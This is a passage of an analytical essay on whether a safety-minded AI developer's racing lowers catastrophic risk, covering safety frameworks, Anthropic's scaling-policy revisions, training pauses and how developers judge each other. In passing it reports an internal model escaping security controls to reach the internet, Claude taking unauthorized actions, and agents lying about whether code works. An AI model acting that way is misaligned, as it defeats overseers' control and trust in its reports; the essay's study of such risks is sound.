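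The order fits Amodei's account, but others were also encouraging companies to adopt such frameworks. METR, under an earlier name, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the industry. The British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the third, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, and they seem much more likely to have been keeping a promise to governments than responding to a loss of recruits to Anthropic.

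Imitation is a better explanation for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which moved earlier and competed with Anthropic for the same researchers, but even for them its effect is hard to separate from that of the summits. Anthropic may also deserve some credit for the government pressure, because officials find it easier to ask for something a company has already done. These frameworks would probably have come without Anthropic, but later and perhaps in a vaguer form.

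The spread of these frameworks doesn't show how much safer they made anyone. A framework is a company's promise about what it will do when a model becomes dangerous, and it requires little of the company until then. Frameworks are easy to copy, so their spread is weak evidence that K would also copy a decision that required a large sacrifice. Rivals can also follow a developer that weakens its commitments, and Anthropic has since loosened some of its own.

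In October 2026, Amodei replied to a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports several of them, including the decision to delay the general release of Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Until then, it gave access to only a few partners, who used the models to defend against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

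For the race to the top to reduce the risk by much, a careful developer would have to get rivals to make decisions like this, and there is little sign so far that they have. By October, Anthropic itself said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay usefully gave defenders time to prepare, but it did not stop others from reaching a similar level within months.

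Another of the nine decisions suggests that the market sometimes rewards less caution. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and Amodei said that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win customers from Anthropic. If the race to the top were working for biological safeguards, those rivals would advertise how strict their own are.

Amodei's list also includes Anthropic's part in SB 53, California's AI safety law. Unlike the recruitment mechanism, a law affects K whether or not its recruits and customers care about safety, so legislation may be the most dependable way for a careful company to change a confident one. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, would rely on regulation much more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom,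 but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. He thinks that new technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable unless regulation changes the incentives, and that AI companies shouldn't police themselves.

Rivals have at least echoed Anthropic's words. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But a researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and public pressure on all the companies was growing, so agreeing was easy for any chief executive that week and may not show Anthropic's influence. Anthropic also decided to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House Accord soon recommended this to the rest of the industry. If rivals now do the same, it will be similarly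 unclear whether they are following Anthropic or the White House.

### What the market rewards without any help

A company may not need a careful rival to become more careful. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in his essay *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His evidence is the automated audits described earlier, on which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved during 2025.

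A business won't keep paying for an agent that lies about whether its code works, so developers who think alignment is easy have as much reason to fix this problem as developers who think it is hard.

If Rinehart is right, the improvement at OpenAI and Google can't all be credited to Anthropic's presence. In the entry test, suppose again that the risk if K wins the race is 50% instead of 60%, but that customers caused the improvement and would have done so without C. K's risk when it builds alone then also falls, from 50% to 40%. With C in the race, the total risk is 40%, the same as if C had stayed out. C's arrival therefore lowers the risk by ten points if C caused K's improvement, but not at all if customers did.

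The audit results don't show whether rivals improved because of Anthropic or because of customer demand, since both were factors. Anthropic developed the auditing tool that Rinehart describes and released it for others to use, so rivals may have improved partly with its help. Rivals also had paying customers who wanted better-behaved models.

xAI is the awkward case for both explanations. Rinehart calls its results "a different story altogether". It sells to the same market as the others and can use the same published methods, yet neither was enough to make it keep up. That matters more than its share of the companies in the race would suggest, because the "better us than them" argument is about the least careful developer that might win. A race to the top that improves Google and OpenAI but not xAI lowers the risk mainly where it was already lower.

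Customers also reward only the kind of alignment they can notice. They will stop using a model that deceives them about a spreadsheet, but they can't respond to a problem that hasn't shown up yet in a model's behavior. Rinehart accepts that the improvement may not continue as models become more capable. A careful competitor is one of the few things that might give K a reason to spend money on those later problems, since K doesn't believe in the danger and its customers can't see it.

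## Does a careful developer stay careful while it races?

Joining a race lowers the risk only if the cautious developer stays much safer than its rival, and competition makes that harder. In the example of C and K, C's arrival cut the overall risk from 50% to 45%, because C's AI carried a 30% risk, K's carried a 60% risk, and each was equally likely to win. If C's standards slip during the race until its AI carries a 40% risk, the overall risk returns to 50%, the same as if C had stayed out, even though C's AI is still 20 percentage points safer than K's.

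### How care slips

C can excuse any shortcut by pointing out that it makes a careless K less likely to win. But by C's own figures, a shortcut that raised its risk from 30% to 40% would be worthwhile only if it also raised C's chance of winning from 50% to more than 75%.

Joining the race also changes what C compares itself with. Before C joined, the alternative was K working alone, at 50% risk. If C now thinks K would keep racing even if C dropped out, the alternative is K at 60%. C could let its own risk drift up to 55% and still be right that dropping out would make things worse. The overall risk would then be 57.5%, compared with 50% if C had never joined. "Better us than them" can therefore remain true at every step while C does more and more harm.

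A developer that foresees this can write down its limits before it comes under pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI both did, and both later changed those limits.

### Staying behind the frontier

Anthropic's earliest restraint was about releases. In its 2023 statement, it said only that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", but some people who spoke to Amodei got the impression of a firmer commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, understood that the company would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to go first.

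The first two generations of Claude fitted that description, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 did not, since Anthropic considered it ahead of the competition. Some employees have since said that holding back was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. The evidence for a promise is people's memories of private conversations, so it is hard to say that Anthropic broke one. But its behaviour did change, and investors who had relied on its restraint learned of the change from a product launch.

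Anthropic's language changed too. In 2023 the company worried about falling "far behind the frontier". In 2026, after the White House published its accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". That is a much stronger claim. Amodei's own view counts against it, since he thinks a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

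### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its most definite promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and set safeguards for each. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company describing this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

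A footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, extended this exception to ordinary competition. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to act. The company dropped the promise itself sixteen months after the second version.

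In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic listed measures it would carry out whatever its rivals did, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of these is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

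The main reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the overall risk depends on every developer, so keeping its own models safe would not be enough. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least protected companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer study safety at the frontier or do the public much good. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

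Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. He added that nobody can currently reach the highest security standards. He wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if others didn't follow, but he accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that its commitments were binding.

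In exchange, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it would grade itself against. It also promised to make "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard a rival adopts, if it could do so at similar cost. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover.

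The central argument holds up in C and K's race. If C's risk is still 30% and a pause would let K win, the pause raises the overall risk from 45% to 60%, or to 50% if K eases off once C has paused. But C could give the same justification if its risk rose to 40% or 55%. The old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models regardless of what anyone else did. A limit like that stops a developer's risk from drifting up towards its rival's, and the new policy does less to prevent this drift.

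Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps prompted governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk while justifying deployment probably won't. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders were harsher. They considered the change a broken commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

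Later revisions strengthened oversight in one way and weakened it in another. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. The company had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of the Risk Reports. But it had also narrowed the group of employees entitled to see those reports unredacted, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

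### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A year earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

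Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. It is better than a silent retreat, mainly because OpenAI has to announce what it is doing. But the last condition is much too weak for a company that justifies racing by its greater care. If a company only has to be safer than the worst developer, the worst developer can lower everyone's standards. If K's risk is 60% and C's is 59%, C is the more protective of the two, but the overall risk is 59.5%, compared with 50% if C had never joined. C has to be at least 20 points safer than K before its presence helps.

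The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness. Once one dangerous system is on the market, each company can conclude that releasing another would add little risk. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old exception would likewise have encouraged the company to claim that any extra risk was minor even when it wasn't.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI then began rewriting the framework. The timing invites suspicion, but the company was also spending more on safety. Its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting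 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Choices that cost money

Written rules are only part of the evidence, since a company can weaken a promise and still behave well. Amodei argued roughly this in October 2026, in his reply to nine criticisms of Anthropic published by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz lists the criticisms along with the reply.

Four of Calvin's criticisms concerned speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and was spending heavily on accelerating AI research, and Claude was leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two criticisms concerned commitments. They were about version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The rest concerned its dealings with government, including the letter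 to Congress about Claude's break-ins, the remark about second place, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws.

Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the last three better. It is fair to call the computing deals ordinary business, but such deals also narrow a careful company's options. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers needs revenue to pay for them, and a long pause puts that revenue at risk.

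Amodei's own list of nine costly choices included the Mythos delay, the strict biological safeguards, the support for California's SB 53, an essay on AI policy, and a dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic had also supported controls on chip exports, refused to sell to companies based in China, published long safety reports, and pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei argued that these nine choices far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

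A company can give up a lot without making its AI any safer. Only three of the nine choices bear directly on how dangerous Anthropic's own models are: the biological safeguards, the Mythos delay and, to a lesser extent, the safety reports. The stock pledge may do a great deal of good without changing the risk from a C victory. Export controls slow Chinese developers, which may be good for safety but also protects Anthropic's lead.

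### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a sacrifice that bears much more directly on risk. Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement.

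Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that they came from the teams that pretrain models, train them further by trial and error, and run them efficiently. Anthropic had already reassigned other staff, partly in response to problems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs.

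Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it paused part of its work without any promise obliging it to. That is real evidence against the view that the new policy left only words. But Anthropic may have lost less ground by pausing then than it would have at another time, because a main rival had just paused too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet without permission. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic was giving up.

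Another commenter asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the next few weeks on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. That is plausible, but outsiders would then depend on a leak to find out.

| Anthropic's choice | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
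|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards | Whether the models refuse, and how easily people get round the refusals | How much business it lost |
| Mythos delay | The date of general release | How far ahead the model was |
| Support for SB 53 | Public statements and the final law | What the company argued for in private |
| Safety reports | The published text | Redacted passages and internal data |
| Pretraining delay | Almost nothing | That a run was due in November, and what the computers did instead |
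| Staff moved to safety | Very little | Who moved, for how long, and how many stayed on capabilities |

The choices that most affect the risk of losing control are the hardest to check. Outside evaluators working inside the company could confirm the last two, if Anthropic gives them access and lets them publish their findings. Outsiders have trouble checking even simpler facts about AI companies. For example, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

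### What it takes to spend a lead

Anthropic still promises to use a lead for safety in one case. If it has a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will stop delaying if it comes to believe it no longer has "a significant lead".

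The promise would rarely apply. Under the July 2026 definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has helped double the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which comes close to meeting the second condition, but METR looked at well-specified tasks and Anthropic's test covers capabilities overall. Even if a model qualified, Anthropic would need to know what its rivals were about to finish, and they have strong reasons to keep that secret.

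A developer that slows down also has to slow its internal work. A developer that holds back a product while using it to build the next one is still advancing, and may even widen its lead. Under Amodei's new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, which at least addresses this problem. The developer also has to protect its weights, because a rival that steals them catches up at once. Using part of the six-week delay for security therefore makes sense as preparation for a longer one.

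A pause also helps only if there is safety work that a few extra weeks would help to finish. A company losing money every day will be tempted to choose the quickest fix that makes a worrying test result go away, whether or not it removes the cause. Under Anthropic's rule, the pause can also end because the developer has lost its lead, even if the problem is still unsolved. The developer would then be level with its rival and know that its own model was dangerous, so it would need a reason to stop that doesn't depend on being ahead.

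### How long leads last

Public rankings suggest that leads are very short. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Google's model at the top of its index on 28 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 twelve days later, and the firm ranked it first.

Amodei's estimate is longer. He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Given those gaps, he called a six-week delay "very substantial". It would use up half of a three-month lead. He has an interest in making the delay look damaging, but he also knows what Anthropic has not released.

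The rankings mostly exclude unreleased models. Mythos's lead over the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in exploiting security flaws lasted about four months counting from general release, or about eight counting from February, when Anthropic already had Mythos. The longer figure fits Amodei's range for China. In the roughly four months between February and general release, a careful developer could have been using its lead for safety while outsiders saw no lead.

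Two companies with the same overall score can also differ in particular skills. One may be months ahead at automating AI research, the lead that matters most for what happens next. Faster progress shortens any lead measured in time. If models improve twice as fast and the gap in ability stays the same, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks.

Rankings are especially misleading about a company that holds back its best model for safety work, because the company will appear to be behind a rival that releases every model immediately. If the company's managers, investors or staff judge the race by the rankings, they may press it to hurry to close a gap that doesn't exist.

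## Can a developer trust its belief that it is the careful one?

Several AI developers can each believe that they are the safest, but at most one of them can be right. The others then race because of a mistaken belief that feels just like a true one to them. Tan reads Amodei, Musk and Altman as each justifying speed on the grounds that they are more careful than their rivals. His reading of Altman is doubtful, but two such leaders are enough to create the problem.

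C can do harm by joining the race even if it is right that it is the safer developer. In the earlier example, where each is equally likely to win, C believes that its AI carries a 30% risk in a race against K's 60%. If C's true advantage is 15 percentage points instead of 30, it is still safer than K, but its joining the race raises the total risk from 50% to 52.5%.

| C's true safety advantage while racing | Total risk if C joins | Compared with K alone (50%) |
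|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 45% | 5 points lower |
| 20 points | 50% | The same |
| 15 points | 52.5% | 2.5 points higher |
| None | 60% | 10 points higher |

C therefore has to be fairly sure of its advantage. Suppose it thinks the advantage is either the full 30 points or nothing. Joining then lowers the expected risk only if C gives the full advantage a probability above two-thirds. If C knew only that it was one of three developers equally convinced of being the safest, it should put its chance of being right at one in three.

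C knows more than that, but mostly about itself. Its managers have watched their own staff postpone a release over an odd test result. If K's staff did the same last month, C's managers probably never heard about it, because newspapers report scandals but usually not quiet precautions. Even an honest developer will tend to overrate its own caution on evidence like this.

### The unilateralist's curse

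A group can take a harmful step too often even if nobody in it is biased or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth, which happens to have the most optimistic estimate of the benefits, goes ahead, and the result affects everyone.

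In their model, each of N agents estimates an action's value to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If each agent has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is 29% with two agents, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

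Auctions have a similar problem. The highest bidder for an oil field has probably overestimated the oil, so a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. By the same logic, an agent should estimate what an action is worth assuming that everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

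Tan's formula for the saviour premium is a poor fit for this curse, which he says it formalises. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but the saviour premium exists only if it matters who acts. In their model, the agent that sees the least harm acts, whereas in Tan's formula a developer that thinks itself safer deploys sooner the more harm it fears. Tan's formula also leaves out the number of agents, although the curse gets worse as that number grows.

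The premium is an error only if the developer is wrong to think it is safer. In that case, the problem may simply be overconfidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, sets optimism bias aside as "unrelated to the curse".

A version of the curse does apply when people decide whether to found a careful AI company. Suppose ten possible founders would each be 15 points safer than K, but would need to be 20 points safer to do any good. Each estimates its own advantage without bias, but with a typical error of 10 points, so each has a 31% chance of estimating more than 20. On average, three of the ten start companies, and the chance that at least one does is more than 97%. Those who start one believe, on average, that they are 26 points safer than K. They can make this overestimate without being vain, because the people with lower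 estimates don't start companies.

The curse can also stop a good action that needs everyone's consent. Suppose three developers would all benefit from slowing down together, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one refuses is 49%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues more or less concede this about the past in their 2016 paper. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and presumably would not have if he had deferred to his colleagues. They reply that earlier societies may have been far too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone helped to correct a bias towards obedience. AI companies do not seem to have a similar excess of caution to correct,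 since investors will pay people large sums to start them.

### What a rival's disagreement should change

C also has to decide what to make of K's disagreement about the danger, since K employs able people and has seen much of the same evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability if two conditions hold. The first is that they started from the same *priors*, the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. The second is that each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

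If both developers reason well from the same starting point, their estimates can differ only if one has evidence the other lacks. Each can then treat the other's estimate as a clue to that evidence. If K is calmer than C expected, K may have seen something reassuring.

AI developers don't meet these conditions. Bostrom and colleagues single out identical priors as a problem, and people who expect a new kind of mind to be controllable unless shown otherwise have different priors from people who expect the opposite. The theorem also requires honest estimates. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said that leading figures talk about the risks much more cautiously in public than in private, and that privately they are really afraid of what they are building.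 If he is right, a company that judges its rivals by their public statements will overestimate how much they disagree with it.

Still, if capable people disagree with you, you should give some weight to the possibility that they are right. In the example of C and K, K thinks the risk is 1% no matter who builds the AI or how fast. If C gives K's view a 50% chance of being right, its expected benefit from joining the race falls from 5 points to 2.5. Doubt about how dangerous AI is therefore shrinks the benefit but doesn't make joining a mistake. But if C doubts that it is the more careful developer, joining becomes a mistake once its confidence in its 30-point advantage falls below two-thirds.

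K has much more to change. By C's figures, if C is racing, K adds 25 points of risk by racing too. K values the extra prize at only 5 points, so it would do better to go slowly if it gave C's view more than a 20% chance of being right. If C were going slowly, the threshold would be 12.5%. K can think C is probably wrong and still have good reason to slow down, which would let C slow down as well.

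K may reply that C's alarm is poor evidence, because a company that calls AI dangerous may hope for regulations that hurt its competitors. That is a fair reason for K to discount what C says, but K would have to discount it heavily to get below one in eight.

### The case that the cautious developer is mistaken

A confident developer can defend its view without being reckless. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse the arguments about AI that guests made in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and find where the two sides disagree. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI research, makes much of the confident side's case. He expects AI to become more capable gradually, which leaves time to fix problems as they appear. He also expects defences to keep up with attacks. If someone uses an AI to manipulate people, he expects those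 people's own AI assistants to filter out its messages, much as email software filters out spam.

Other optimistic guests argued that AI systems, being designed by people, would lack the drives evolution gave animals and so would have no motive to seize power. Ten speakers said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That argument is weaker now, given how fast METR found Anthropic's models improving in 2026, but the other arguments don't depend on it.

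Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, rejects the comparison with ordinary security. He argues that a company can recover from a break-in, but nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. This is probably the most important point at issue between him and LeCun, because LeCun's history of measures and countermeasures is reassuring only about failures that leave someone alive to respond.

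LeCun also thinks that breakthroughs spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive advantage. This should trouble a cautious developer even if it rejects everything else he says. If he is right, C can't protect the world by building the technology first, because K will have it a few months later.

Cautious people have also raised false alarms. Before OpenAI trained GPT-3, Amodei's safety team there worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, and the worry helped delay a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. One false alarm proves little, since a team that never raised one would probably miss some real dangers. But a company that recruits people because they are worried about AI should expect its average employee to be more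 worried than the evidence alone would make them, just as the founders in the earlier example were more confident than they should have been.

### A motive to think badly of rivals

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) argued in November 2026 that Anthropic has a reason to distrust its competitors whether or not they deserve it. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, later led a team that built tools for its researchers, and left about three months before he wrote the letter. He says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

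Zarkesh accepts that the founders were sincere, and thinks the trouble follows from their sincerity. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and it becomes easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might leave Anthropic behind. By his account, the company first doubted whether it should work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and now considers it desirable to push towards self-improving AI.

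This gives Anthropic what he calls an institutional incentive to stay pessimistic about other companies, especially OpenAI, because the better it thinks of them, the harder it is to defend its own speed on safety grounds. In C's case, a small change of view would be enough to remove the safety argument for racing. If C came to think that K's AI was 10 points less dangerous than it had supposed, the risk would be 40% if K builds alone and 50% from K's AI in a race. The total risk with C in the race would then be 40%, the same as if C stayed out, so joining would not reduce the risk even though C would still be 20 points safer than K.

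Zarkesh felt the same pull. He had been proud of his work and found the thought that it might have done harm very unsettling. In such a position, he writes, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He says he saw how far this had shaped his thinking only after he left and talked to hundreds of people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media.

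He praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, the precedents it set for transparency, and its efforts to make people aware of the risks. He also calls its recent decisions to admit outside evaluators, delay its next training run, and move many researchers to safety "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". He weighs these against how much the company has sped up the race and the damage he thinks its hostility to OpenAI and China has done to cooperation.

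Zarkesh gives a small example of that hostility. OpenAI had published its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which companies normally guard closely because it indicates how fast they are progressing. Zarkesh thinks this could help developers agree on a common pace, and saw it as a peace offering. Amodei gave it one sentence in his long essay on pacing, which Zarkesh found dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Zarkesh also admits that OpenAI may favour this measure out of self-interest, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do.

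Amodei's essay appeared as Zarkesh was finishing the letter, so it is not a reply, but it contains a possible answer. Amodei defends Anthropic mainly by its influence on others, and a company can influence rivals it respects. A developer that relied only on this defence could still think well of OpenAI. It would also have less reason to be in front, since it could set an example from a close second place. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic's example works even now, because he thinks the company has already alienated the people it is trying to lead.

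An incentive to believe something doesn't make the belief false. OpenAI may be careless, but Anthropic has the same motive to say so whether or not it's true. Zarkesh's argument lowers the value of Anthropic's opinion as evidence, so an outsider has to look at what the companies do. The opinions of everyone else involved are weaker evidence for the same reason. K has a financial motive to think alignment is easy, and someone who quit Anthropic has a motive to think he was right to leave.

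### How far do the developers disagree?

C and K are an extreme pair, since C puts the risk at 45% if both race and K puts it at 1%. The known gaps look smaller among the people who run the leading companies. Amodei and Musk both put the risk at 10% or more, and Hassabis and Altman also say it is real. Zarkesh says that as he saw more of Anthropic's competitors come to share its concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the thought that his work was doing harm.

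Some developers really are confident. Z Finance reported in August 2026 that the heads of Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had all recently criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly. They complained, among other things, that he was too gloomy about the risks and had exaggerated the dangers of openly released models. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had dismissed Musk's fears in much the same way ten years earlier.

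Companies can behave differently even when their chief executives agree. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not yet fully grasped the size of the risk, whereas people at Anthropic mostly had. By his account, this understanding had trapped Anthropic in the "better us than them" argument. Having worked at both companies makes him an unusually good witness, though he had just resigned from one of them in protest.

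Informed people who disagree about extinction seem to disagree mostly about how AI will develop. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the subject and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. They then looked for the point where each pair diverged. About 40% of these points concerned cause and effect, such as whether a network of good AIs could restrain a bad one. Another 26% were forecasts, 19% were present facts, and only 11% were values. The arguments came from podcast guests, who are not a sample of AI developers, and language models did the sorting. But an earlier project that had opposing experts argue for months reached a similar conclusion. Those experts hardly moved towards agreement, which suggests that C shouldn't expect to persuade K.

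This is partly good news, because evidence can settle a forecast. The quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI looks different. Z Finance reports that Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, so much that some Anthropic staff joke about it. *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), 量子位's Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's reporting in The Atlantic, traces the distrust to 2017. OpenAI needed money and considered a plan called "Countries", under which states including the United States, China and Russia would pay to compete for early use of AGI. Amodei warned colleagues by email that this could intensify the rivalry between states and leave OpenAI unable to control their use of the technology. OpenAI later shelved the plan.

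That is a reasonable complaint against a company, and Zarkesh himself accepts that Anthropic's distrust has historical causes. But it concerns judgement and who would hold power, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would train a model carelessly in 2026. The "better us than them" argument depends on that question.

### Which developer is safer?

The best comparative evidence so far comes from testing models. On the automated audits described earlier, OpenAI's best model did about as well as Anthropic's, while xAI's models did much worse. These audits cover failures that developers already know how to measure, so the results are only a rough guide to which developer would better handle failures they don't yet know how to measure.

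Accidents are harder to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to the other's security failures in 2026. A count of such incidents would favour whichever company searched for them less thoroughly. A developer that has ten incidents and detects 80% of them will have eight to report. A sloppier one that has twenty and detects 30% will have six, and will look safer.

Decisions that require a sacrifice are somewhat better evidence, and Anthropic has a respectable record of making them. But OpenAI has made some too, and it paused its training before Anthropic did.

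None of this comes close to measuring the difference in the probability of catastrophe. C needs an advantage of 20 points, and no audit or list of incidents can distinguish 20 points from 10. The evidence does support a rough ranking, in which Anthropic is probably a good deal safer than xAI but may or may not be much safer than OpenAI. Anthropic's case for racing is therefore strongest if a company like xAI would otherwise win, and quite weak if OpenAI probably would.

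### The German bomb

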